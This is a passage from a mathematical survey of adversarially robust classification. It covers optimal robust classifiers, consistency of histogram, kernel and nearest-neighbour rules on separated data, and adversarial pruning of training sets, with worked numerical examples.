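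If the classes have unequal sizes, some examples of the larger class have no partner. García Trillos and Murray handle this case by coupling the whole distribution with a copy of itself in which every label is reversed. In this version, which Bungert and colleagues restate, a pair costs 0 only if its members are at most 2r apart and have the same label after the reversal. The least robust error is again (1 − D)/2, where D is the lowest average cost. This error equals the largest probability of +1 examples that can be paired with separate −1 examples within 2r, which is the quantity computed by hand in the narrow-interval example. For a finite sample, finding it is a matching problem, a fact that adversarial pruning uses.

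### Two normal distributions

Suppose the classes are equally likely and normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means +1 and −1. The Bayes classifier is the threshold at 0. A +1 example is safe from attack if it lies more than r above 0, so the threshold's robust error on this class is Φ(r − 1), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The error on the other class is the same by symmetry, so the overall robust error is about 0.16 at r = 0, 0.31 at r = 0.5 and 0.40 at r = 0.75.

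For r < 1, this is optimal by the same argument as in the earlier example with unequal class sizes. The attack shifts the class means to ±(1 − r), and the Bayes error for the shifted distributions is also Φ(r − 1).

At r = 1 the adversary can make the two classes identical, so no classifier has a robust error below 1/2. Every threshold and both constant classifiers attain this value. For r > 1 the minimum robust error is still 1/2, and both constant classifiers attain it, although neither shares the problem's symmetry between the labels. The threshold at 0 has robust error Φ(r − 1), which is now above 1/2.

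In higher dimensions, Bhagoji and colleagues prove that a linear classifier is optimal for two equally likely normal classes with the same covariance and opposite means. The best attack again shifts each class by a constant amount, chosen to bring the means as close together as possible relative to the spread of the data. The effect on the classifier depends on how distance is measured. If the features are independent with variance 1 and distance is Euclidean, the adversary moves the means straight towards each other and the best linear boundary stays in place. If the adversary can change all features at once, each by up to r, features whose means differ little between the classes become useless for classification.

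For example, suppose one feature has mean ±1 and 100 others have means ±0.1, with signs matching the label. At r = 0.1 the adversary can make all 100 weak features uninformative, so the optimal classifier uses only the first feature.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier, which uses all features | 0.079 | 0.262 |
| Threshold at 0 on the first feature, which is r-optimal | 0.159 | 0.184 |

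Together the weak features halve the ordinary error, but a classifier that relies on them gives the adversary 101 places to intervene.

### When the optimum is unique

Two r-optimal classifiers may differ only where the label has no effect. In the earlier example with no inputs between 0.35 and 0.65, an r-optimal classifier at r = 0.1 must predict −1 up to 0.45 and +1 from 0.55, but may label the points in between arbitrarily. Counting all these classifiers as different solutions would be unhelpful.

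*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) uses a definition that ignores such differences. Let A₁ and A₂ be the +1 regions of two r-optimal classifiers. The classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel set that contains A₁ ∩ A₂ and lies inside A₁ ∪ A₂ is also the +1 region of an r-optimal classifier. This means that relabeling the points on which they disagree, in any way, does not increase the robust error. The r-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all r-optimal classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

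In the example with the gap, the optimum is unique up to degeneracy. For the normal distributions with means ±1, it is unique for r < 1 but not for r ≥ 1, where both constant classifiers are optimal. These disagree everywhere, so they would be equivalent only if every classifier were r-optimal, but a classifier that alternates between labels over short distances has a robust error of 1. Uniqueness also fails in the narrow-interval example at r = 0.01875, where the optimum jumps. At this radius, predicting −1 on an interval of width 0.0625 and predicting it nowhere are both optimal, but predicting it on a smaller interval is not.

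A unique Bayes classifier does not guarantee a unique optimum, even at small radii. Without the gap, η jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at 0.5, and all thresholds within r of the jump are equally astute and, for small r, r-optimal. A classifier that alternates between labels on that strip is not r-optimal, because it is robust on fewer inputs. The thresholds are therefore not equivalent, although the only Bayes classifier is the threshold at 0.5. Frank reports another such distribution and leaves open which conditions rule this out. A unique Bayes classifier and sufficiently regular densities may ensure uniqueness at small radii, but nobody has proved this in general.

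When inputs on a line have a density, one can check uniqueness up to degeneracy by solving the balance condition for the boundary points and comparing the robust errors of the solutions. This works because every r-optimal classifier is then equivalent up to degeneracy to one whose boundary points are more than 2r apart. Frank uses this method to find that two normal classes with the same mean and different variances have a unique optimum at every radius. The method does not carry over to higher dimensions, where some distributions have no r-optimal classifier with a sufficiently regular boundary. When the inputs have a density, uniqueness up to degeneracy also determines whether training by minimising a convex surrogate loss leads to an r-optimal classifier.

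### How close the optimum is to the Bayes classifier

Morris and Murray (2024) showed that r-optimal classifiers approach the Bayes classifier as r tends to zero. They also gave a first bound on the rate: under regularity conditions, the Hausdorff distance between the two is at most of order r^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. In ten dimensions, r would have to shrink by a factor of 10¹² to reduce this bound tenfold. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a much stronger bound. Within any bounded region, the distance is at most of order r if the Bayes classifier has a smooth boundary, and at most of order √r if the boundary has corners but no cusps.

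Their theorem applies to any norm, with smoothness defined to suit the norm, and places three conditions on the class densities. The densities must be continuous everywhere and change at a bounded rate near the Bayes boundary. Inputs must occur everywhere. The difference between the two densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary, so that the correct label becomes clear away from it. In Frank's example where the optimal boundary moves from 1/3 to (1 + r)/3, the shift is indeed proportional to r.

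The two rates come from a trade-off between ordinary error and perimeter. Suppose the optimal +1 region extends a distance D beyond the Bayes classifier's +1 region, and we cut a ball out of the excess. Near the farthest point, the −1 density exceeds the +1 density by an amount of order D, so the cut reduces ordinary error by order D per unit of volume. It also creates new boundary, which increases the robust error by about r divided by the ball's radius per unit of volume. Near a corner, the ball's radius may have to be as small as D, so this increase is of order r/D. No cut can reduce the robust error of an optimal region, so D is at most of order √r. Along a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed size fits however small D is, so the increase is of order r, and D is at most of order r.

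Morris and colleagues also prove both rates for classifiers that minimise the robust error on a training sample. In ten dimensions at r = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these results require on the order of 10¹⁵ examples for a boundary with corners and more than 10²⁰ for a smooth one. Morris and colleagues attribute part of this requirement to their method of proof, and expect about r^(−d) examples, or 10¹⁰ in this case, to be enough for a smooth boundary.

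All these rates assume that the Bayes classifier is unique. If η(x) = 1/2 on a region, any labelling of that region is Bayes-optimal, but some labellings are more robust than others. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) proves that, under regularity conditions, the r-optimal classifiers approach a Bayes classifier with the smallest perimeter as r → 0. On a line where η falls from above 1/2 to exactly 1/2 on an interval and then below it, the limit has a single boundary in that interval, at the point where inputs are rarest.

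### Estimating the least robust error from a sample

One can estimate the least robust error of a distribution by calculating it for a sample, but the result may be very sensitive to the exact positions of the inputs. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) shows this with three equally likely classes, each concentrated at one point of the plane: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the two coordinates, and r = 1. The adversary can move all three points to the origin, where no classifier is right more than a third of the time, so the least robust error is 2/3. If the third point is shifted left by any amount, however small, it is more than 2r from the other two. The adversary can then only confuse the first two classes with each other, and the least robust error drops to 1/3.

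Because of such jumps, Kim and Kwon replace the fixed radius with a gradual penalty. The adversary can move an input any distance s, but a penalty such as (s/r)^q, with q > 1, is subtracted from the error it causes. For large q this approximates the fixed radius, since the penalty is close to zero below r and very large above it. They prove a central limit theorem that holds if a certain dual problem has a unique solution g. The minimum penalised error on a sample of size n, minus its expected value and multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution as n grows. The variance of this limit is the variance of g(x, y), which measures how much an example contributes to the error. For two classes, g is unique if both have densities and connected supports, and if some examples remain unmatched in the corresponding transport problem.

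This theorem describes how much the estimate varies around its average, which may differ from the true value. The average is generally too low, because the best classifier for a sample is fitted to the same examples used to measure its error. In a second theorem, Kim and Kwon add random noise to the inputs and obtain a normal distribution centred on the true value for the noisy data. Neither theorem covers an adversary with a fixed radius, so neither provides confidence intervals for the least robust error L_r.

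## Why some consistent learning rules are not robust, and a condition that suffices

The greatest astuteness any classifier can have at radius r, written A*_r from here on, depends only on the distribution, but a learning rule has to approach it from a sample. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri showed that ordinary consistency does not ensure this, even on distributions where some classifier has perfect astuteness. They also found a condition on the weights of a weight function that ensures it when the classes are far enough apart.

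### The definition of r-consistency

A learning rule is r-consistent if, for every distribution, every tolerance ε, every failure probability δ and every slack γ between 0 and r, there is a sample size N such that, for n ≥ N, the rule's classifier f_n satisfies

A_{r−γ}(f_n) ≥ A*_r − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. If this holds for one particular distribution, the rule is r-consistent with respect to that distribution. The definition compares scores rather than classifiers because a distribution can have several r-optimal classifiers.

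Apart from the slack γ, this is the definition of consistency with astuteness in place of accuracy. The definition includes slack because a rule may not be able to find the exact position of the best boundary from a finite sample. Suppose that 90% of examples are at 0 with label +1, the other 10% are at 0.2 with label −1, and the adversary can move inputs by any distance less than r = 0.1. A threshold at exactly 0.1 is astute on every example. A kernel classifier with the Gaussian kernel and bandwidth h has its boundary at about 0.1 + 5.5h², because the more common class has more total weight. The boundary approaches 0.1 as h shrinks but stays to the right of it, so the adversary can always move the −1 examples across. The astuteness at radius 0.1 therefore stays at 0.9. At any smaller radius, it reaches 1 once h is small enough, which is all the definition requires.

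Because of the slack, an r-consistent rule can do better than A*_r. In the earlier example with four inputs at the corners of a square, A*_r is 1/2 for closed balls, but perfect astuteness is possible at any smaller radius, and a good rule reaches it.

### Distributions with well-separated classes

In an r-separated distribution, differently labelled inputs are more than 2r apart, so there is no label noise and the Bayes error is zero. The classifier that predicts +1 within r of the +1 inputs and −1 everywhere else has astuteness 1.

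A consistent rule can predict anything in the gaps between the classes, where no training examples appear. If an adversary can reach a point in one of these gaps, an r-consistent rule must give that point the label of the nearest data.

### Histograms and empty cells

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give a histogram on [0, 1] as an example of a consistent rule that is not r-consistent. Inputs with label +1 are uniform on [0, 1/4) and inputs with label −1 are uniform on (1/2, 1]. The classes are at least 0.25 apart, so the distribution is r-separated for r = 0.1.

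The histogram first splits [0, 1] at 1/2. With enough data, the left half contains more than k_n training points, so the histogram splits it again at 1/4. The cell [1/4, 1/2) never contains any points, so the histogram never splits it and gives it the default label −1. This puts the boundary at 0.25, the edge of the +1 inputs, rather than at 0.375, the middle of the gap.

The accuracy still tends to 1, because no test input falls in the gap. But at r = 0.1, the adversary can push every +1 input at or above 0.15 into the empty cell. These are 40% of the +1 examples, or 20% of all examples if the classes are equally common, so the astuteness is 0.8. A threshold at 0.375 has astuteness 1.

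The figure of 0.8 also depends on two conditions that the example doesn't state. First, the adversary must stay inside [0, 1]. If it could move inputs below 0, where the histogram has no cell and again predicts −1, it could also defeat the +1 examples below 0.1, and the astuteness would be 0.6. Second, k_n must not grow too slowly. If it grows more slowly than log n, some of the many small cells among the +1 inputs are empty by chance. These empty cells are too rare to affect the accuracy, but in a large sample every +1 input has one within the adversary's reach, so the astuteness tends to 0.5.

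A different default label does not solve the problem. If empty cells get the label +1, the boundary moves to 1/2, and the adversary can defeat the −1 examples below 0.6 instead, so the astuteness is 0.9. The textbook histogram with equal cubes has the same weakness, because a cell without votes is a tie and ties go to a fixed label. As *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* points out, histograms have no mechanism for classifying points outside the support of the data (the region where inputs occur). One could give each empty cell the label of the nearest training example, but the rule would then be a nearest-neighbour classifier in those cells.

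### Kernels that decay too slowly

A kernel that is positive everywhere gives every training point positive weight at every location, so the classifier never needs a default label. Its boundary can still be in the wrong place. Suppose 10% of examples are at −1 with label −1 and 90% are at +1 with label +1. The two points are 2 apart, so the distribution is r-separated for every r below 1, and the best boundary is at 0.

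Take the kernel K(u) = 1/(1 + u²). In a large sample, the classifier predicts +1 at x if

0.9 / (1 + (1 − x)²/h²) > 0.1 / (1 + (1 + x)²/h²).

As the bandwidth h tends to zero, the 1s in the denominators become negligible, and between the two points the inequality becomes 9(1 + x)² > (1 − x)². This holds when 3(1 + x) > 1 − x, or x > −0.5. The boundary therefore tends to −0.5 instead of 0. At x = −0.25, for example, the rule predicts +1 for small h because the +1 examples outnumber the −1 examples nine to one, even though the −1 examples are only three-fifths as far away.

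The classifier labels both data points correctly once h is small, so its accuracy is 1. But for r between 0.5 and 1, the adversary can move the −1 examples across the boundary, so the astuteness is at most 0.9. Always predicting +1 is just as astute. If only 1% of examples had label −1, the boundary would tend to about −0.82, and an adversary with a radius of 0.19 could move those examples across it.

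The rule is universally consistent on the line despite this failure. Under the usual conditions on the bandwidth, the lecture notes *Kernel Classification Rules* prove universal consistency for every kernel that is bounded, non-negative and decreasing with distance, and has a finite integral. The kernel 1/(1 + u²) has all four properties in one dimension, where its integral is π.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use the same two points to show that some condition on the kernel is necessary, but the kernel they give does not work as an example. It is K(u) = exp(−min(|u|, 0.2)²), which never falls below exp(−0.04), or about 0.961. At the point −1, the −1 examples have a total vote of 0.1 and the +1 examples have about 0.9 × 0.961 = 0.865. The classifier therefore predicts +1 there, so its accuracy is only 0.9 and the rule is not consistent. The kernel 1/(1 + u²) avoids this problem because it tends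 to zero.

The position of the boundary depends on how quickly the kernel decays:

| Kernel K(u) | Limit of the boundary as h → 0 | Its distance from the −1 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + u²) | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/(1 + u⁴) | −0.27 | 0.73 |
| 1/(1 + u¹⁰) | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| exp(−u) | 0 | 1 |
| exp(−u²) | 0 | 1 |

The boundary is at about −1.1h with the exponential kernel exp(−u) and at about −0.55h² with the Gaussian kernel, so in both cases it tends to 0 with the bandwidth. With a kernel that decays like a power of the distance, the boundary does not tend to 0, because once h is small only the ratio of the two distances matters, and a smaller bandwidth does not change this ratio.

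*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* reports the same contrast in an experiment on synthetic data shaped like overlaid circles, with 20% of labels flipped. A polynomial kernel had good accuracy, but its astuteness fell as the robustness region around each input grew. An exponential kernel's astuteness approached the best possible value for every region size. Each measurement averaged only three trials of 20 test points, which is enough to show the trend but not to give precise values.

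Kernels that are zero beyond some distance decay as fast as possible, but they fail for the same reason as histograms. If K(u) = 1 for u ≤ 1 and 0 otherwise, every training point has zero weight in the middle of a gap once h_n is small, so the labels tie. Under the definition in *Kernel Classification Rules*, ties always go to the same label. On the distribution from the histogram example, the boundary then tends to 0.25 and the astuteness again tends to 0.8.

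### A fixed number of neighbours and noisy labels

Nearest-neighbour classifiers have neither problem, since every point has a nearest training example and the classifier always uses its label. They fail for a different reason at points x where labels are noisy, meaning η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues proved that if k stays fixed as the sample grows, the robustness radius of the k-nearest-neighbour classifier at such an x tends to 0 in probability. The theorem assumes that the inputs have a density and that η is continuous near x. Wang and colleagues say the same result holds for inputs with a density on a lower-dimensional surface.

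The proof looks for two points near x that get different predictions:

1. Choose any distance, however small, and place m disjoint balls within that distance of x. Each ball should have positive probability, and η should stay away from 0 and 1 inside it.
2. With enough data, each ball contains at least k training points. The k nearest neighbours of each ball's centre then lie inside that ball, so the predictions at different centres depend on different training examples.
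3. At each centre, the probability that all k neighbours have label +1 is at least p^k, where p is the smallest value of η in the balls. The probability that this happens at none of the m centres is at most (1 − p^k)^m, which is close to zero for large m. The same argument gives a centre where all k neighbours have label −1.

The classifier therefore predicts both labels within the chosen distance of x. Whichever label it predicts at x, an adversary can change the prediction by moving x an arbitrarily small distance.

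For example, suppose η = 0.9 around x. With k = 1, each centre has a 10% chance of the prediction −1, and 29 balls are enough to find such a centre with 95% probability. With k = 5, the prediction is −1 if at least three of the five neighbours have that label. This has a probability of about 0.9%, so about 350 balls are enough. A larger fixed k delays the failure but does not prevent it, since the number of disjoint balls with k points each keeps growing with the sample.

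Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the true label is +1 everywhere, and 1% of labels are wrong. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier predicts −1 at every mislabelled training example. For an input at least 0.1 from both ends, the probability that no mislabelled example lies within 0.1 of it is 82% with 100 training examples, 14% with 1,000 and practically zero with 10,000, so more data makes the classifier less robust. Its accuracy stays near 98% over the same range.

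With a fixed k, the nearest-neighbor rule is not consistent, because its limiting error under label noise is generally above the Bayes error, as Devroye and colleagues show. But some consistent versions also lack robustness, namely those in which k grows more slowly than log n.

The noise is essential to this failure. Wang and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed k, the classifier becomes astute at radius r at inputs surrounded by a noiseless region of a single label. The region must include every point the adversary can reach and a neighbourhood of positive probability around each of these points. The result therefore does not cover gaps between the classes, where there is no data.

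### A condition on the weights

The condition that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri found covers gaps as well. Let X be a test input, let x_1, …, x_n be the training inputs, and let w_i(x') be the weight of x_i in the vote at x'. For two distances a < b, let

Z_{a,b}(X) is the maximum, over all x' within distance a of X, of the sum of the weights w_i(x') on training points x_i farther than b from x'.

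Their theorem states that a weight function is r-consistent with respect to every r-separated distribution for which E[Z_{a,b}(X)] tends to 0 as n grows, for all 0 < a < b. The expectation is over the test input and the training sample.

This strengthens the second of Stone's three conditions for universal consistency, which requires the weight on distant training points to vanish at the test input. Here the weight must vanish at the worst point an adversary can reach from the test input. The distance b must also be larger than a. A test input eventually has training points arbitrarily close to it, but the adversary may reach a point in a gap in the data, with no training points closer than about a, so the condition must allow weight on points at that distance.

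Stone's second condition alone makes a rule consistent on an r-separated distribution, because all inputs within 2r of X have the same label as X. His other two conditions, which deal with label noise and a discontinuous η, are not needed.

The slowly decaying kernel violates the new condition, as the two-point example shows with a = 0.6 and b = 1. The adversary can move the input −1 to x' = −0.4, where the +1 examples are 1.4 away and have about 62% of the weight in the limit. Since 10% of test inputs are at −1, the expectation stays above 0.06. A histogram fails the condition in a more basic way because an empty cell has no weights that sum to 1. Nearest neighbours with a fixed k satisfy the condition even when labels are noisy, but the theorem does not cover that case because a distribution with label noise is not r-separated.

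The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For instance, if all examples have the same label, every weight function whose weights sum to 1 predicts correctly.

### Why the condition is sufficient

Suppose X has label +1 and the adversary moves it to x', at most r − γ away. Every −1 training example is more than 2r from X, so it is more than r + γ from x'. If the training points farther than r from x' have less than half of the total weight, then so do the −1 examples, and the classifier predicts +1. The condition with a = r − γ and b = r ensures this bound on the weight for most test inputs.

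Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri make this precise by covering most of the data with a finite number of small balls. They assume that the input space is totally bounded, which means that finitely many balls of any given radius are enough to cover it. Any bounded region of d-dimensional space has this property. The proof has three steps, for any ε > 0 and any γ below r/3:

1. Choose finitely many balls of radius γ that together contain more than 1 − ε of the probability, and discard any ball with probability zero. Let α be the smallest probability of the remaining balls. Since there are finitely many, α is positive.
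2. Call a sample bad if, at some point x* within r − 3γ of one of the balls, the training points farther than r from x* have at least a third of the weight. The ball is at most 2γ across, so x* is within r − γ of every point in it. Each test input in the ball therefore has Z_{r−γ,r}(X) ≥ 1/3. The ball has probability at least α, so the average of Z over test inputs is at least α/3 for a bad sample. The probability of a bad sample is then at most 3/α times E[Z_{r−γ,r}(X)], which tends to zero.
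3. Take a sample that is not bad, and a ball that contains +1 inputs. The ball is too small to contain −1 inputs as well, and all its points are more than 2r − 2γ from every −1 training example. A point within r − 3γ of the ball is therefore more than r + γ from every −1 example. These examples have less than a third of the weight there, so the classifier predicts +1. The argument for the other label is the same.

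The classifier is therefore astute at radius r − 3γ on all the balls, and its astuteness at that radius is at least 1 − ε. ε and γ can be arbitrarily small, as r-consistency requires.

A shorter proof does not use the balls. The classifier is astute at radius r − γ wherever Z_{r−γ,r}(X) is below 1/2, and by Markov's inequality the probability that Z is 1/2 or more is at most twice its expectation. Since the expectation tends to zero, the astuteness tends to 1. The cover is more useful for checking the condition for particular rules, which comes next.

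### Nearest neighbours

If k_n/n tends to 0, the k_n-nearest-neighbour classifier satisfies the condition, so it is r-consistent with respect to every r-separated distribution. Choose distances a < b and a radius γ with a + 2γ < b, and cover most of the data with balls of radius γ as before. With high probability, each ball contains at least nα/2 training points, which is more than k_n once n is large. If X is in one of the balls and x' is within a of X, all the training points in that ball are within a + 2γ of x'. The k_n nearest neighbours of x' are then all closer than b, so points farther than b get zero weight. This argument fails only for test inputs outside the balls and samples that leave some ball with too few points, and both have a small probability.

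Universal consistency also requires k_n to grow without bound, but k = 1 is enough for r-consistency on separated data. On the distribution from the histogram example, the boundary of the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier is halfway between the largest +1 training input and the smallest −1 training input, so it tends to 0.375. At r = 0.1, any boundary between 0.35 and 0.4 gives perfect astuteness. With 100 training examples of each class, the boundary lies in this range with probability above 99.99%. The histogram's astuteness stays at or below 0.8 even with unlimited data.

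How much data the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier needs depends on how much the distance between classes exceeds the required separation. Suppose that differently labelled inputs are more than 2R apart, with R > r. The classifier is astute at X if some training example is within 2(R − r) of X. This example is at most 2R − r from any x' within r of X, while every example with the other label is farther than that from x'. In the histogram example, 2(R − r) is 0.05.

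In high dimensions, such a nearby example can be very rare. If inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube of side 1 and distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, the chance that a given training example is within 0.05 of X is only about 1 in 10¹⁰. The theorem guarantees astuteness only in the limit, and getting close to that limit with data like this may take more examples than anyone could collect. If the inputs lie on a curve or another low-dimensional set, far fewer examples are enough.

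### Kernels

A kernel classifier is r-consistent with respect to every r-separated distribution if h_n tends to 0 and the kernel satisfies

K(cu)/K(u) → 0 as u → ∞, for every c > 1.

In other words, a training point that is even slightly farther away than another must have a negligible vote in comparison once both are many bandwidths away. The proof uses the same balls as for nearest neighbours. Let x' be within a of a test input in one of the balls. At least nα/2 training points are within a + 2γ of x', and at most n are farther than b. If K is decreasing, the vote of any far point is at most

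K(b/h_n) / K((a + 2γ)/h_n)

times the vote of any near point. This ratio has the form K(cu)/K(u) with c = b/(a + 2γ) > 1 and u = (a + 2γ)/h_n, so it tends to 0 as the bandwidth shrinks. The total weight of the far points is at most 2/α times the ratio, and it also tends to 0.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's proof requires a decreasing K to bound the votes of all far points at once, but they do not list this among their assumptions. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* includes the assumption in its theorem on kernels.

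The ratio falls at very different rates for different kernels. For c = 1.1 and u = 10, it is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the Gaussian kernel, 0.37 for the exponential kernel and 0.83 for 1/(1 + u²). At u = 100, it is about 0.00005 for the exponential kernel but still 0.83 for 1/(1 + u²), because there the ratio tends to 1/c². The exponential kernel therefore satisfies the condition but may need a much smaller bandwidth than the Gaussian.

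The bandwidth can shrink arbitrarily fast, because separated classes have no label noise to average out. With a very small bandwidth, the nearest training point has almost all of the weight, so a Gaussian kernel classifier makes nearly the same predictions as the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri leave open exactly which kernels are r-consistent on separated data. The two-point example rules out many that violate their condition. Suppose that, for some c > 1, K(cu)/K(u) tends to a positive number q, and that a fraction m of the examples are at −1 with label −1 and the rest are at +1 with label +1. At the point that is c times as far from +1 as from −1, the +1 examples outweigh the −1 examples in the limit if (1 − m)q > m, or equivalently if m < q/(1 + q). This point is 2/(1 + c) from the −1 examples, which is less than 1, so the rule is not r-consistent for radii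 between 2/(1 + c) and 1. All kernels that decay like a power of the distance fail in this way.

### An experiment on two half-moons

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri compared the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier with a histogram on the half-moons data, a synthetic set of two interlocking half circles in the plane, one for each class. In the version without noise, the data are r-separated for r = 0.1, where distance is the larger of the two coordinate differences. They trained both classifiers on increasingly large samples and measured the share of test examples on which each was astute at radius 0.1.

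Both classifiers divide the plane into convex cells with one label each, so the closest successful attack on an input is the closest point of a cell with the wrong label. An exact method from Yang and colleagues was used to find this point for the nearest-neighbour classifier. For the histogram, whose cells are squares, it is enough to check whether any square with the wrong label comes within 0.1 of the input. Robustness could therefore be tested without relying on attacks that might miss a wrongly labelled point.

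As the training set grew, the nearest-neighbour classifier's astuteness approached 1, as the theorem predicts, while the histogram's approached 0.5. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri suggest that the histogram probably does this because its cells shrink as data accumulate. Without noise, the inputs lie exactly on two curves, so small cells just off the curves are empty and get the default label −1. An adversary can then defeat a +1 example by moving it slightly off its curve, but −1 examples are safe because the default label is correct for them. If the adversary can defeat every +1 example and no −1 example, the astuteness is 0.5, which matches the result. Their pictures of histograms trained on 500 and 3,000 examples also show that the vulnerable regions grow with the sample.

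## Pruning the training data so that nearest neighbours and kernels become optimal

In most real data the classes overlap or some labels are noisy, and a few stray examples are enough to make the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier fragile. Yang and colleagues proposed adversarial pruning, which deletes as few training examples as possible so that the rest are r-separated, and then trains any non-parametric classifier on them. Researchers had pruned training data for nearest neighbours since the 1960s, but to improve accuracy rather than robustness. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later proved that adversarial pruning makes nearest neighbours and suitable kernels r-consistent for every distribution, including those with label noise.

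### Finding the examples to delete

The algorithm treats the choice of examples as a problem about graphs:

1. Make a graph with one vertex for each training example, and join two examples if they have different labels and are at most 2r apart.
2. Find a maximum matching, which is the largest possible set of edges in which no two edges share an example.
3. Convert the matching into a minimum vertex cover, which is the smallest set of examples that includes at least one end of every edge.
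4. Delete the examples in the cover and train the classifier on the rest.

No edges remain after the deletion, so the remaining examples are r-separated. They are also the largest r-separated subset, because any such subset must leave out at least one end of every edge.

With two labels, every edge joins a +1 example to a −1 example. König's theorem states that in such a graph the minimum vertex cover has exactly as many vertices as the maximum matching has edges. The standard method for converting a maximum matching into a minimum cover is a search that starts from all +1 examples the matching leaves out. The search follows every edge from a +1 example to a −1 example, then the matching edge back to another +1 example, until it reaches no new examples. The cover consists of the −1 examples that the search reaches and the +1 examples that it doesn't.

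The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds a maximum matching in time O(m√n), where n is the number of examples and m is the number of edges. Yang and colleagues observe that m is often small in practice. If m is proportional to n, the running time grows as n^(3/2). But if the classes overlap and r stays fixed, m eventually grows in proportion to n², and the running time grows as n^(5/2).

With three or more classes, finding the largest separated subset is NP-hard, so no efficient exact algorithm is known. A greedy method repeatedly picks an edge and deletes both of its endpoints until no edges are left. The remaining examples are then separated, and the method deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

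### A worked example

Let r = 0.08, so 2r = 0.16, and take eight training examples on a line. The examples at 0, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.75 have label +1, and those at 0.15, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 have label −1.

The graph has six edges. Three join the −1 example at 0.15 to the +1 examples at 0, 0.10 and 0.20. The other three join the +1 example at 0.75 to the −1 examples at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. Every edge includes 0.15 or 0.75, so a matching can have at most two edges. One matching with two edges pairs 0.10 with 0.15 and 0.70 with 0.75.

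This matching leaves out the +1 examples at 0 and 0.20. The search starts from these two, goes to the −1 example at 0.15, then follows the matching edge to 0.10 and ends there. The algorithm deletes the −1 example at 0.15 because the search reached it, and the +1 example at 0.75 because the search did not.

The remaining +1 examples are at 0, 0.10 and 0.20, and the remaining −1 examples are at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier trained on these six examples has a single boundary at 0.40 and is astute at all six. Trained on all eight examples, it has five boundaries, at 0.125, 0.175, 0.40, 0.725 and 0.825. It labels all eight correctly but is astute at only two, the ones at 0 and 0.60.

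### The least robust error on a sample

The size of the maximum matching also bounds how well any classifier can do on the sample. If the matching has M pairs, every classifier fails to be astute at M or more examples, because the midpoint argument shows that no classifier is astute at both examples in a pair.

Any point within r of an example in the pruned sample is more than r from every remaining example with the other label. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the pruned sample is therefore astute at all n − M remaining examples and fails on at most M of the n original examples, so the lowest possible robust error on the original sample is exactly M/n. In the worked example it is 2/8, or 0.25.

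This is the finite-sample form of the optimal transport formula, which Bhagoji and colleagues also used matching to evaluate on sets of images. Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, use the same quantity to choose radii for experiments. On one of their datasets, an adversary with r = 0.1 does not change the best possible score. On another, no classifier can do better at that radius than always predicting the more common label. Comparing defences in either case would reveal little, so they choose radii at which the best possible score lies between these extremes. They also find that decision trees with one or two levels sometimes reach the best possible score on the training data.

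### How pruning removes label noise

Suppose a region is less than 2r across and η = 0.9 throughout it. Every +1 example in the region has an edge to every −1 example, so a separated subset can contain only one of the two labels there. Of 1,000 examples in the region, about 900 have label +1. Unless examples outside the region change the balance, the largest separated subset contains these and excludes the rest. Pruning therefore removes the noisy labels before training, so they can't affect even a classifier that uses a single neighbour.

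In the earlier example with inputs uniform on [0, 1] and 1% of labels wrong, the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier loses almost all its astuteness at r = 0.1 once it has 10,000 training examples. Pruning deletes the roughly 100 mislabelled examples, because keeping one would mean deleting over a thousand correctly labelled ones nearby. The classifier then predicts +1 everywhere, and its astuteness is 0.99.

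Where the more common label changes from place to place, pruning has to weigh regions against each other, as the separated-sets problem does for the whole distribution. The earlier narrow-interval example has η = 0.2 between 0.45 and 0.55 and η = 0.9 elsewhere. With 10,000 examples and r = 0.01, pruning deletes approximately the following:

- 900 examples with label −1 outside the interval
- 120 examples with label +1 between 0.47 and 0.53
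- all 400 examples between 0.45 and 0.47 or between 0.53 and 0.55

The 8,580 remaining examples match the greatest possible astuteness of 0.858. The nearest-neighbour boundaries fall in the middle of the two gaps, at about 0.46 and 0.54, the same as those of the r-optimal classifier. At r = 0.02, the largest separated subset consists of all the +1 examples, so the classifier predicts +1 everywhere, which is again r-optimal.

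### The consistency theorem

The theorem for separated distributions does not apply directly to a pruned sample, because whether one example stays depends on the others, so the remaining examples are not independent draws from any distribution. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore state the condition in terms of the pruned sample itself.

Let x_1, …, x_m be the inputs that remain after pruning n examples at radius r, and let w_j(x') be the weight of x_j at the point x' when the rule is trained on them. As before, let Z_{a,b}(x_i) be the maximum, over all x' within distance a of x_i, of the total weight on remaining points farther than b from x'. The theorem states that pruning followed by the weight function is r-consistent with respect to a distribution if

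E[ (1/m) Σ_i Z_{a,b}(x_i) ] → 0 as n → ∞, for all 0 < a < b.

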